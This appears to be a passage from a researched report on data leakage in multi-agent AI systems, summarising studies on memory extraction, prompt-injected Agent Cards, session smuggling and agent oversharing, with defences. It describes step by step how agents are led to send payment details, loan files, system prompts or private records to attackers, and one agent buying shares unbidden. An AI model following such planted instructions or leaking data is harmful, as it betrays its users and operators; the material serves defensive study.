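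Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, developed an attack of this kind called MEXTRA. The attacker can only send requests to the agent. In each request, the attacker asks for the examples the agent retrieved from memory instead of a solution to a task, and specifies an output format that the agent can produce.

Researchers tested this kind of questioning on two agents that ran on GPT-4o, each with 200 past records in memory. One agent answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, and retrieves four entries from its memory per request. The other shops on a simulated website and retrieves three. With 30 requests written by GPT-4, the researchers recovered 50 different past queries from the health-records agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The health queries included questions about a numbered patient's sex, medication and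 last stay in intensive care.

Specifying the output mattered most for the shopping agent, which can only search and click, not write an answer. The past queries therefore came out in the website's search box. When the requests did not specify the output, the yield of past queries fell from 26 to 6 for this agent, but only from 50 to 36 for the health-records agent, which can return text.

### Why the yield flattens

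Thirty requests can retrieve at most 30 × 4 = 120 entries from the health-records agent's memory and 90 from the shopping agent's. They retrieved only 55 and 27 different entries, because many requests retrieved the same ones. The agents then repeated nearly all of these, so the attack was limited mainly by the overlap between retrievals rather than by the model withholding entries.

This also explains why a bigger memory doesn't leak in proportion to its size. The table shows how many past queries 30 requests recovered.

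| Agent and retrieval method | 50 records | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, edit distance | 31 | 43 | 50 | 51 | 58 | 59 |
| Health records, embeddings | 14 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| Shopping, edit distance | 23 | 36 | 46 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Shopping, embeddings | 18 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 31 | 34 |

Edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. When edit distance was used, storing ten times as many health records less than doubled the number that leaked. The share that leaked fell from 62% to 12%, so an agent with few records stands to lose a larger share of them.

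Retrieval by embeddings leaked less because the requests all meant much the same thing, so their embeddings were close together and retrieved the same entries. An attacker can get round this by mentioning different subjects. When Wang, He and colleagues included different product categories in 50 requests, the number of different entries that the shopping agent retrieved rose from 35 to 84, though it didn't reveal all of them. A rival importer knows the trade, so it could easily list the right goods.

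The yield also flattens only if the number of requests stays the same. As requests rose from 10 to 50, the number of recovered queries kept growing without slowing significantly. After 50 requests, the attacker had more than 30% of the 200 records if the agent retrieved them by edit distance and more than 10% if it used embeddings. Retrieving fewer entries per request reduced the leak but also gives the agent fewer examples to work from.

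Real agents may leak less than this. The memory in the experiment never changed, whereas a live agent might also store the attacker's requests. Those requests resemble one another, so later ones might retrieve earlier ones instead of other customers' records. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. One of them, Llama 3 70B, leaked only 17 queries as a shopping agent, but this seems to be because it worked poorly in that role. It completed 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for the GPT models.

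Wang, He and colleagues discuss several defences but did not test any. The system prompt could include a rule to refuse requests for past queries, though the researchers expect attackers to make their requests look harmless. The agent could paraphrase what it returns, but sensitive details may remain. It could also remove identifying details before it stores a record, but this may make the record less useful as an example. Removing details would probably suit the customs broker, because an entry without the supplier and the price still shows how to classify a helmet.

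### A separate memory for each partner

The agents in these tests kept one memory for all their users. Giving each user a separate memory is a more thorough defence. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that production systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 already tie each user's memory to a unique identifier. An attacker can then retrieve only their own records, no matter how they word the request, so MEXTRA no longer works.

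The broker could likewise keep a separate memory for each importer. Its agent could then no longer use what it learned from one importer's helmets to classify another's, which is much of the reason for having a memory. The broker would also have to verify who is asking, since anyone who successfully posed as the first importer would get that importer's records.

Separate memories do not protect against a malicious tool. Suppose the broker's agent converts invoices with an outside exchange-rate service. The service needs only an amount, two currencies and a date, but it receives whatever the agent writes into the call. Gao and colleagues used an attack called SPORE to show that a malicious tool can get an agent to send it records from memory this way. The agent retrieves the records while working for their rightful owner, so the separation between users does not stop the attack. The tool's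 replies steer the agent towards parts of the memory it has not yet sent, and can leave content in memory that restarts the extraction later. A tool that was harmless when the broker installed it can become malicious, because its developer can change the replies at any time without touching the broker's software.

Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on an agent that ran on GPT-5-mini and had a memory of 200 medical consultations. The tool obtained 80% of the records when there was no limit on how often users invoked it, which in practice meant 200 times. When they invoked it 20 times and asked ordinary questions in between, it obtained 47%. An adapted version of MEXTRA obtained only 3% in both cases, largely because it kept retrieving the same records.

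A single use of the tool can be enough if its effect lasts. In a further test, the user used the tool once and then asked 200 everyday questions in new conversations. The tool obtained 76.5% of the records when the questions were close to a topic the attacker had chosen, and 42% when they were mostly unrelated to it. An attentive user might notice that something was wrong, however, because only 61.5% of users' requests got a proper answer in the test with 200 uses.

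The attack also worked on agents built with two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, where the tool obtained between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. Gao and colleagues set up these agents themselves and filled them with test data.

Gao and colleagues tried two defences against their SPORE attack in the test with frequent use. A second language model that checked the tool's replies for hidden instructions reduced the loss from 80% to 54%. A rule in the system prompt against sending out private data reduced it to 32.5%. The same rule reduced the loss from the strongest older attack from 30% to 1.5%. Gao and colleagues had used an automated search to find wording for SPORE that gets past such rules, and they conclude that defences written in ordinary language will remain vulnerable to attackers who do this.

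They recommend, but have not tested, separating memory by tool as well as by user, so that each tool can receive only the kinds of record it needs. This separation would be simple for the exchange-rate service, which needs no records, but harder for a service that checks suppliers against sanctions lists, because that service has to receive the suppliers' names.

### If all partners share one memory

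Neither team tested an agent that works for several organisations, so the effect of these attacks on the customs broker can only be inferred from the design. If its agent keeps one memory for all importers, each importer is in the position of a MEXTRA user. Suppose the memory holds 200 requests, 20 from each of ten importers. If one importer recovered 50 of them at random, about 45 would belong to the others. AgentNet's agents would be exposed in the same way, since their memories are not divided by client and also contain results from other agents.

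A malicious exchange-rate service could also collect every importer's records, whichever importer's shipment the agent was working on. With separate memories, each call would expose only the records of the importer whose shipment it concerned. But the broker uses the same service for everyone, so the service could still collect the records one importer at a time. Gao and colleagues add that a tool can require a login that identifies the user the agent is acting for, and then file each record under that user's name.

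The importers' own agents face a similar risk. If the broker's agent replies with a question about the goods, the importer's agent may search its own memory for related entries before it answers. A dishonest broker is then much like a malicious tool, because the broker's messages influence what the agent retrieves and the broker receives the result. A separate memory for each partner would help a great deal, because the importer's agent could retrieve only records of its past dealings with this broker, most of which the broker already knows.

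### How far away the curious agent is

In a larger network, the agent seeking private information may have no direct contact with the agent that has it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, developed a test called MAMA to measure how much this protects the information. They gave one agent a private document, such as an adoption certificate with a name, dates and an identifying number. All the agents then discussed a question they could answer without the document, such as what the identifying number is for, while one of them tried to collect the private details. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages and wrote a new one. Liu and colleagues call the private document the agent's memory, but it isn't a searchable store like the broker's.

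With four agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker obtained 29.65% of the private details when every agent could talk to every other, and 17.47% when the agents were connected in a tree. The attacker's distance from the document made a larger difference. In a chain of six agents with the document at one end, the attacker obtained 21.8% when next to the agent holding it, then 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% with each step further away.

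The network's shape seems to matter mostly because it determines how far the attacker is from the target. In the six-agent placements that Liu and colleagues list individually, attackers next to the target obtained between 22% and 31% of the details whatever the shape, and attackers two steps away obtained between 7% and 16%. The fully connected network did badly because all its agents are neighbours.

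Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks with as much distance as possible between attacker and target. This makes sense for a company that can place its most sensitive agents far from all outsiders. It doesn't help the broker much, because the rival importer is a customer and talks to the broker's agent directly. The broker could put another agent in between, but that agent would also read the messages.

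Ending conversations early would not help much either, since nearly all the leakage happened in the first three or four rounds. Times and places leaked most easily. Names rarely leaked, and regulated numbers, such as credit card numbers, almost never did. The models apparently protected obviously personal details better. But a rival importer wants arrival dates, ports and prices, which are less obviously secret.

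The choice of model mattered more than the shape of the network. With GPT-4o, the average leak was between about 1% and 5% in every shape. At such low rates, the differences between shapes were often no larger than the variation between runs. The attack was also fairly mild. Liu and colleagues presented the collection of information as part of the task, because an openly malicious instruction often made the attacking agent refuse. They did not test any defences.

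### What A2A promises to keep hidden

A partner may be more interested in how the broker's agents work than in the broker's records. A2A treats agents as opaque, so it does not expose their internal workings to partners, and IBM lists protecting intellectual property as one of the benefits.

An agent can cooperate through A2A without revealing its system prompt, but the standard does not control what the agent writes. If a partner persuades the broker's agent to copy its system prompt into an Artifact, A2A delivers it like any other result.

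### Copying a team of agents

Suppose the broker actually uses four agents. One classifies the goods, the next calculates the duty, the third checks sanctions lists and the last writes the declaration. Their prompts contain what the broker has learned over years, such as which product descriptions customs officers tend to question. A competitor that obtained the prompts, the tools and the order in which the agents run could build much the same service at little cost.

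This looks difficult from outside. A customer sends a request to the first agent and sees only what the last one returns, and each agent receives only the output of those directly before it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express the chance of getting a piece of information out as a product:

$$P(\text{extract}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{leak}) \times P(\text{retain})$$

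For an attack to succeed, the request has to reach the targeted agent, that agent has to reveal the information, and all later agents have to keep it in their output. If each step has a 90% chance, the attack succeeds 73% of the time. Attacks designed for single models deal only with the second step, getting the agent to reveal the information. MASLEAK gets each agent to pass on both the request and the information collected so far, much as a computer worm spreads between machines. In its developers' comparison on GPT-4o-mini, MASLEAK scored 0.74 out of 1 overall, while the best of four older attacks scored 0.09.

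Wang, Wang and colleagues generated 810 applications for software development, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. They report average success rates of 87% for stealing system prompts and task instructions and 92% for stealing the architecture. The 87% appears to be the average similarity between the stolen and original texts on GPT-4o (0.853 for system prompts and 0.890 for task instructions), not the share of prompts stolen. The first two columns below are based on a stricter test, in which a text counts only if the attacker recovered all of it word for word, ignoring punctuation.

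| Model | System prompts | Task instructions | Tools | Similarity of the connections (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 80.2% | 56.7% | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.3% | 64.4% | 35.2% | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.7% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 0.890 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.3% | 66.5% | 44.2% | 0.887 |

The attack found the number of agents most easily, scoring at least 0.94 on every model. Huang and Habler recommend limiting the number of requests to defend against this kind of questioning, but the limit would have to be very strict to stop this attack, which typically needed fewer than ten.

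GPT-4o leaked the least in MAMA but leaked the most prompts under MASLEAK. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are generally more vulnerable to prompt extraction. Another likely reason is that safety training teaches models to protect personal data, whereas a company's instructions for calculating customs duty don't look sensitive. MASLEAK is also a much more elaborate attack than the one in MAMA.

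The two studies also had different results for chains, which were among the safest shapes in MAMA and the easiest to copy with MASLEAK. On GPT-4o, MASLEAK's overall score was between 0.90 and 0.94 for chains and between 0.67 and 0.74 for trees. The studies probably differ because the attacker is in a different position. In MAMA, the attacker is one of the agents, and a long chain keeps it away from the document. In MASLEAK, the attacker is a customer who receives the last agent's output, and in a chain everything the earlier agents write travels towards that output. A chain could therefore protect the broker from a dishonest subcontractor at the far end while making its prompts easier for a customer to copy.

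Wang, Wang and colleagues also attacked 20 applications on two existing platforms, CrewAI and Coze. The ten CrewAI applications were public examples that the team ran on its own computers, and the ten on Coze were designed and published by doctoral students for the study. The average overall scores were 79.2% for CrewAI and 81.4% for Coze, though one CrewAI application, a screenplay writer, leaked much less and scored 23%. These are realistic designs, but none was a commercial service whose owner was trying to protect it.

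### Defences against copying

The team used GPT-4o-mini to test several defences that other researchers had designed for single models. Instructions to refuse such requests lowered the overall score only from 0.74 to 0.70. Three other methods try to keep an agent on its original task by putting special marks around outside text so that the model treats it as data, repeating the task after that text, or warning the model in advance that someone may try to change its instructions. The attacker recovered 62% of system prompts in full without a defence, and between 46% and 48% with any of these three. The methods are meant to protect an agent from what a user types, but after the first step in MASLEAK, the request comes from another agent in the system.

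Two methods of detecting the attack did worse. One tells an agent to repeat a set phrase and flags an attack if it doesn't, assuming that a hijacked model no longer follows instructions. It missed 81.8% of attacks, because an agent under MASLEAK's influence still follows instructions well, and it wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless responses. The other flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It rarely raised a false alarm but missed 72.1% of attacks, because their wording was too natural to be flagged.

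The broker would do best to assume that customers will read its prompts, and to leave customers' names, profit margins and passwords out of them. It could also use a program that accepts only the fixed fields of a declaration, such as the tariff code and the duty, from the last agent. That would leave little room for the instructions of four agents, though this is again an inference, since Wang, Wang and colleagues did not test it. Any free-text field would weaken the protection. The shopping agent in MEXTRA could write only in a search box, and it still revealed 26 past queries.

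## Instructions hidden in Agent Cards and agent messages

A partner can also get data out of an agent by prompt injection, hiding the instruction in its description of itself. Suppose a museum's agent is looking for a haulier to take a painting to an exhibition abroad. It reads the Agent Cards of several art-transport companies, each of which contains a description in ordinary language. The agent can also open the museum's loan files, which list insured values, storage rooms and travel dates. If one haulier's description contains an instruction to send those files somewhere, the agent may follow it. The museum keeps the files on its own systems and means to share only a transport request, but the metadata its agent reads can change what the agent sends out.

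### A poisoned card in a hotel booking

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated attack of this kind on a host agent, which takes users' requests and passes them to other companies' agents. The attack has five steps:

1. Before any user makes a request, the host agent downloads and stores the cards of all the remote agents it knows. The description in one card contains hidden instructions.
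2. A user asks for a hotel room and gives a name, a city, dates and payment card details.
3. The host agent builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the booking request, all the stored cards and a list of its tools. It copies the cards word for word.
4. The language model returns a plan. The plan first sends the whole booking, including the payment details, to an address named in the poisoned card, and then delegates the booking to the hotel agent as usual.
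5. The host agent's software carries out both parts of the plan.

The user presumably gets the room and has no reason to suspect anything. The host agent also had permission to use every tool in the plan, including one that could send data to any web address. It could not have carried out the plan as written without such a tool, but removing it might not be enough, because the host agent could also run Python code, which can usually open its own network connections.

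The demonstration shows how a card can cause a leak, but not how likely one is, because it took place in a laboratory and Keysight gives no success rate. Keysight also sells software that simulates the attack so that customers can test their defences.

In this scenario, the poisoned card apparently belonged to the hotel agent, which would have received the booking anyway. The attack would matter more if the card belonged to a company with no part in the task. Since the host agent copies every stored card into its prompt, a taxi firm's card could redirect a hotel booking. In the same way, a haulier could obtain the museum's loan files without ever winning a contract. The museum could reduce this risk by using an ordinary program to shortlist hauliers by country and type of transport, so that the model reads only a few descriptions.

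### A card that attracts every task

An Agent Card can also draw data to an agent by exaggerating its abilities. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up a host agent with four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was a rogue agent, described on its card as able to do everything well and as the agent that should always get the task. The consultant then asked for the value of one pound in dollars. The model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate in its written reasoning, but chose the rogue agent for its supposed versatility and priority.

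This test used a single question and an invented setup, so it doesn't show how often a host agent would choose an agent with a false card. The attacker also needed an agent on the host agent's list, either by taking over a listed one or by getting a new one added. Getting on the list is much easier when a company lets its agent pick partners from an open registry.

Whoever wins a task receives the data that comes with it. A haulier that won all the museum's transport tasks would learn which paintings were travelling, when and where. It could also return false results, as the rogue agent could have done by changing the exchange rate slightly.

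Ghumare explains that A2A describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so a company needs either a language model or its own routing table to match a task to an agent. A routing table that always sends currency questions to the currency agent would have prevented this capture. AgentNet's capability vectors may also be harder to manipulate than an Agent Card, because they change with the ability an agent shows in its work.

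### Instructions in the middle of a conversation

A partner with a harmless Agent Card can still send instructions later. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, calls this agent session smuggling. It works because an A2A task can be a conversation. After the client's agent makes a request, a malicious remote agent adds turns before delivering the result. It uses these turns to give the client's agent instructions, which it can adapt to the replies.

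Unit 42 built a financial assistant and a malicious research assistant to demonstrate the attack. The user asked the financial assistant for their investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer. In these exchanges, the financial assistant disclosed its configuration, its tools and the user's whole session history.

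The portfolio was in that history only because the user had just asked for it. If the financial assistant had handled the news request in a fresh context, it would have had much less to reveal, though it might still have looked up the portfolio again.

In another demonstration, the research assistant delivered the news but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares. The attacker had to know about the buying tool beforehand, and the financial assistant had to be able to use it without asking the user. Unit 42 could see the extra steps in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary.

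Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests. It says any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation has the same weakness, so it does not attribute the attack to a flaw in A2A itself. It considers MCP less exposed because MCP tools generally answer isolated calls and do not remember earlier ones. In SPORE, however, a malicious tool steered an agent over many calls, which suggests that the difference between the protocols is smaller than it looks.

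According to Unit 42, the best defence is to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence, such as a fixed dialogue box or a push notification. This would have stopped the share purchase, but it would have stopped the questions only if the user also had to approve every message to the partner.

Unit 42 also proposes that the client's agent record the purpose of the original request and end the session if the conversation drifts from it. In a conversation about market news, a question about the financial assistant's tools would stand out, but one about which industries the user invests in probably would not.

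### Tests and faults in commercial products

Security researchers have shown that similar attacks work on commercial products. ServiceNow sells a set of agents called Now Assist, which can find and recruit one another. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a user who could write support tickets but not read other people's, and hid an instruction in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the original ticket, which the user could read. The attack worked even though Costello had left ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

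The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. By default, agents on the same channel belonged to the same team and could discover one another. The attack worked only if the administrator's company let the tools for changing records run without supervision. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for such tools and separate teams for agents with different duties.

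ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello likewise describes it as expected behaviour under certain default settings. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, classifies the finding as risk research rather than an incident. The test took place within one organisation and crossed only a boundary between users.

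A similar attack can start outside the company. Willison (2025) summarises another proof of concept, by the security company Cato, against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submits a support ticket with a hidden instruction, and an employee uses an AI function to process the ticket. The AI then follows the instruction with the employee's permissions and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

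On 4 June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in its live MCP server and took the server offline. The bug did not involve prompt injection. Asana's disclosure, quoted by UpGuard (2025), warned customers that some of their information might have been visible to other users of the server. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

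In the Asana case, the fault was in the software that should have kept customers' data apart, so nobody had to mislead an agent. Engineers can correct a faulty access check and test the correction. Prompt injection is harder to fix because the agent may be authorised to read the data it gives away. The Asana case also shows the shared-platform risk that local storage reduces.

### What a signature proves

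Ghumare recommends treating every Agent Card as untrusted input and checking its signature. To sign a card, a company's software removes the signature field and puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It then computes a signature from this text with a private key. A client can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text.

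The A2A Project makes signing Agent Cards optional in its current specification and advises clients to verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

A client also has to find out who owns the key. The signature can include a web address for fetching the public key, so an attacker could write a card in the name of a well-known haulier, sign it with a new key and put the matching public key on their own website. The signature check would succeed. The museum would detect the forgery only if it compared the address with the haulier's real domain or kept its own list of trusted keys. The specification allows such a list but does not require one.

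A genuine signature doesn't make a card safe to read, because a company can sign any text. If the haulier's own staff wrote the hidden instruction, the signature would prove that the card came from the haulier. This might help the museum in a later dispute, but its agent would already have read the instruction.

| What happens | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the haulier's card on its way to the museum | Fails |
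| An impostor signs a false card with a new key | Succeeds, unless the museum checks whose key it is |
| The haulier hides an instruction in its own card | Succeeds |
| The haulier exaggerates its skills | Succeeds |
| The haulier sends instructions later, in a conversation | Succeeds, because the signature covers only the card |

A haulier could also publish an honest card and add an instruction once it has customers. The new version would have a valid signature too. To guard against this, the museum could have someone review each card, store a hash of the approved text, and keep any changed version away from the model until someone has read it.

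Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* describes a further check that ties a card to the account of the program that is supposed to serve it. This stops another program from publishing a convincing copy under a different account. In strict mode, the system marks a card that fails the check as untrusted, while in audit mode it only records the failure and still uses the card for discovery.

A test on MCP gives some idea of the risk that remains after such checks. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an extension that verifies the credentials of MCP servers. With it, 12.4% of attacks still succeeded, mainly through instructions in content that the agent had retrieved legitimately. This rate depends on users reading permission requests carefully, so it could be higher if they get used to clicking "Allow".

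### Permissions and untrusted text in A2A

Under the A2A specification, a remote agent must authenticate every request and check that the caller has permission to make it. For example, a caller that asks for a list of tasks must receive only the tasks it is allowed to see. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the permission check comes before any query that might reveal whether a task exists. The specification lets each agent's operator decide who may see what.

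These rules protect the haulier's agent from its callers. But in Keysight's and Unit 42's demonstrations, the victim was the caller, and its agent misused its own tools. Keysight's host agent sent the booking to the attacker in an ordinary web request, not an A2A request, so A2A's authorisation rules did not apply.

A remote agent that needs an access token or a person's approval can also pause the task in a state called AUTH_REQUIRED and explain to its caller what it needs. A dishonest haulier could use this explanation to ask for access to the museum's files. Ghumare stresses that the state authorises nothing, and that a credential given during one pause should not automatically cover later messages. The specification recommends sending credentials through a separate secure channel. Every agent in a chain of delegations may be able to read credentials sent in the conversation.

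The specification requires agents to validate their input and to clean user-provided content to prevent injection attacks. This is hard for a language model, which reads instructions and data as one text. In *a2a samples*, a collection of example programs, the A2A Project warns developers to treat cards, messages, artifacts and task statuses from outside agents as untrusted. The plans that the Linux Foundation announced for A2A in 2026 still included best practices for security.

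A2A now has more rules on privacy than it did at first. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) criticised an early specification for having no privacy fields and mentioning privacy only in its last line. The current specification requires agents to comply with data protection law, and recommends that they limit how long they keep data and give users a way to request deletion. The article also complained that nothing stops a company from lying in its Agent Card. This is still true, although companies can now sign their cards.

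### Narrower permissions, consent and direct transfer

If an agent may follow a hidden instruction, it helps to limit what it can give away. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, suggest seven changes to A2A for this purpose. They use the example of an agent that books a holiday. Without the changes, it gives a booking agent a payment token that is valid for hours or days. It also has access to the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments. Four of the changes would affect this directly:

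- Tokens for sensitive operations expire after one use or within a set time, between 30 seconds and 5 minutes.
- Each token permits only a specific action, such as paying $1,000 to a named hotel on a named date, or seeing when the user is free.
- A task that involves sensitive data pauses in a new state, USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED, until the user approves the data, the purpose and the recipient.
- Sensitive data goes directly from the user to the service provider, without passing through the agents in between.

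The other changes concern payments. The user would have to confirm sensitive transactions with a text-message code, a fingerprint or a bank login, and A2A would support payment rules such as the EU's PSD2. One approval could cover several related payments, so that users don't tire of requests. In the example, the user approves a total of $1,550 for a hotel, a flight and a taxi. The bank then issues a token valid for five minutes for those payments and asks the user to verify them.

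In Keysight's hotel booking, these changes would have kept the attacker from getting the payment card number. At most, the attacker would have received a token usable only to pay the hotel. The user's name, destination and dates could still have leaked. The new consent state would probably not have prevented this, because it pauses an A2A task and the host agent never opened one with the attacker's address.

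The user's consent also depends on an accurate request. In the holiday example, the agent tells the user what it will share, and a misled agent could describe this wrongly or leave out a recipient. Unit 42's separate confirmation channel would be safer, provided the software shows the actual data and recipient instead of the model's summary.

The July 2025 version of the proposal contains no test of the seven changes, but Louck and colleagues ran a small experiment on the problem itself, using n8n, a platform for automating work. They told one agent to keep certain information private and built another to extract it. The second agent succeeded without advanced techniques. They conclude that the most robust protection is not to give agents confidential information at all.

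*AIP* (2026), a more recent proposal for A2A and MCP, does include test results. It describes tokens that can pass permissions along a chain of agents while limiting what each agent may do. The system enforced these limits in all 100 test cases and rejected all 600 attacks in six categories. Ordinary signed tokens missed two of the categories. In a test with a real language model, the checks added an average of 2.4 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds.

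Such tokens do not prevent an agent from using a permission for the wrong reason. If the museum's agent may send loan files to hauliers, a hidden instruction could still make it send the wrong file. It would be safer if the agent that reads the hauliers' cards had no access to the loan files. Once a staff member has chosen a haulier, an ordinary program could send that haulier the painting's dimensions, the addresses and the dates.

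## Oversharing in ordinary teamwork, without an attacker

Even without an attacker, agents give data away by putting more into their messages than the recipient needs. Suppose a firm that inspects wind turbines has to move an appointment with a wind farm because its engineer, Sofia Lindqvist, is having radiotherapy and cannot work on site on Tuesdays or Thursdays until 27 June. The firm's personnel agent asks a scheduling agent to arrange a new date with the wind farm. The scheduling agent needs to know which days she is unavailable, but not that she is having radiotherapy.

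### Clean answers, leaking messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation but had sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. Anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

To measure how common such cases are, they designed 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. The median scenario contained 29 sensitive facts, and the task required three of them. Five language models worked through each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if any fact outside the permitted set appeared, even in paraphrase. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94.

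| Where the fact appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| The two agents' shared memory | 46.7% |
| Final output of the two agents | 27.2% |
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |

The paper also reports that internal channels leak 2.1 times as much as final outputs. This ratio uses the average of messages and memory:

$$\frac{(68.8 + 46.7)/2}{27.2} \approx 2.1$$

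Messages alone leaked 2.5 times as often as outputs. A company that checks only outputs misses about 60% of the runs that leaked, since 68.9% of all runs leaked somewhere and 41.7% had a clean output but leaked in a message or the memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations missed, which understates the problem because it is a share of all runs, including those that didn't leak.

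Every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the output. Replacing shared memory with local storage would therefore not have reduced the number of runs that leaked, provided the agents otherwise behaved the same.

Half the scenarios include an attack, but the attacks made almost no difference to how often data leaked. Without an attack, messages leaked private data in 69.3% of runs and outputs did in 26.6%. The choice of model mattered much more than the presence of an attack. Messages leaked data in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models tested date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

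The rate also depends on the setup. In a smaller test of four software frameworks for building agents, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of attack-free scenarios. In the main test, attack-free runs leaked just as often as runs with attacks, so the attacks can't explain its higher rate, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to them.

### Why agents tell each other more

Models may overshare with other agents because they learned from conversations with people to protect privacy. In *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah gave four models the same confidential records and the same rules, and changed only the description of the recipient. When the models answered in plain text, they leaked data in 83.3% of cases if the recipient was described as a person and in 94.8% if it was described as an AI agent. These rates are high because the requests were designed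 to draw out personal data. In a test without such pressure, the rate was 12%.

A follow-up with GPT-4o suggests that the technical setting matters more than whether the recipient is a machine. The model revealed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically significant. With Llama 3.3 70B, the follow-up found no significant effect.

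The answer format also affected how often the models leaked. When they had to reply in JSON, a format with named fields, they leaked to agents in 83.1% of cases, almost the same rate as to people. The turbine firm might therefore reduce leaks a little by having its agents exchange fields instead of paragraphs.

Agents also overshare when they call tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and found at least one unnecessary personal detail in 81% to 88% of tool calls. Explicit privacy instructions reduced that share from 81.5% to 36% for GPT-4o, but only from 81% to 76.2% for a Llama model.

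### More agents, more recipients

A message can also travel further than its sender intended. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios in each of six network layouts. The smallest had a coordinator and one worker. The others were a coordinator with six workers, a seven-agent hierarchy, and groups of four, seven and ten agents in which every agent could talk to every other. The added agents took part in the work but had no permission to see the protected facts.

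In bigger networks, leaked facts reached more recipients, but the share of scenarios with any leak hardly changed, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. Disclosure to the added agents was 0% in the smallest network, which has no added agents. In the hierarchy it reached 49.9% without an attacker and 52.2% with the strongest simulated attacker. If the scheduling agent brings in other agents to book travel, a hotel and a crane, information about Sofia's radiotherapy may reach all of them.

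The number of agents mattered little once there were more than two. When all agents could talk to one another, the added agents learned a protected fact in 45.6% of attack-free scenarios with four agents and 44.7% with ten.

A layout's risk depends on the software that runs it. The hierarchy was the worst layout in LangGraph, the framework used for the main test, but in AutoGen its disclosure rate was only 24.7%, compared with up to 37.5% for the groups. AutoGen's agents have to repeat a fact in each new message, so it often gets left out. Disclosure in AutoGen's hierarchy was 34% when an added agent was a direct neighbour of the agent with the fact, but 2.8% when all the added agents were further away. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that later agents can read, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%. The MAMA tests found that private details are less likely to reach more distant agents,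 but this seems to hold only if agents pass the details on by message.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also compared eight frameworks using the same scenarios and the same model. Leakage was 43.4% with AutoGen and between 21% and 26% with LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, but below 0.7% with Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK. The highest rate was about 150 times the lowest, which was 0.29%. Some of the low rates may partly reflect agents getting facts wrong. With LlamaIndex, only 36% of the checkable values were correct. However, the gap between the high-leakage and low-leakage frameworks remained when the researchers counted only exact values.

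How much agents overshare also depends on the language model. The added agents learned protected facts in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in only 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the hierarchy, Gemini passed on structured details such as birth dates and account numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%.

When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the exchange disclosed the protected fact 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for other kinds of turn. For example, if the wind farm's agent asks whether Sofia is ill, the scheduling agent may confirm that she is. In these tests, the researchers found no confirmed case of an agent piecing together a fact that nobody had disclosed. A later section examines that risk.

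### Redaction and its cost

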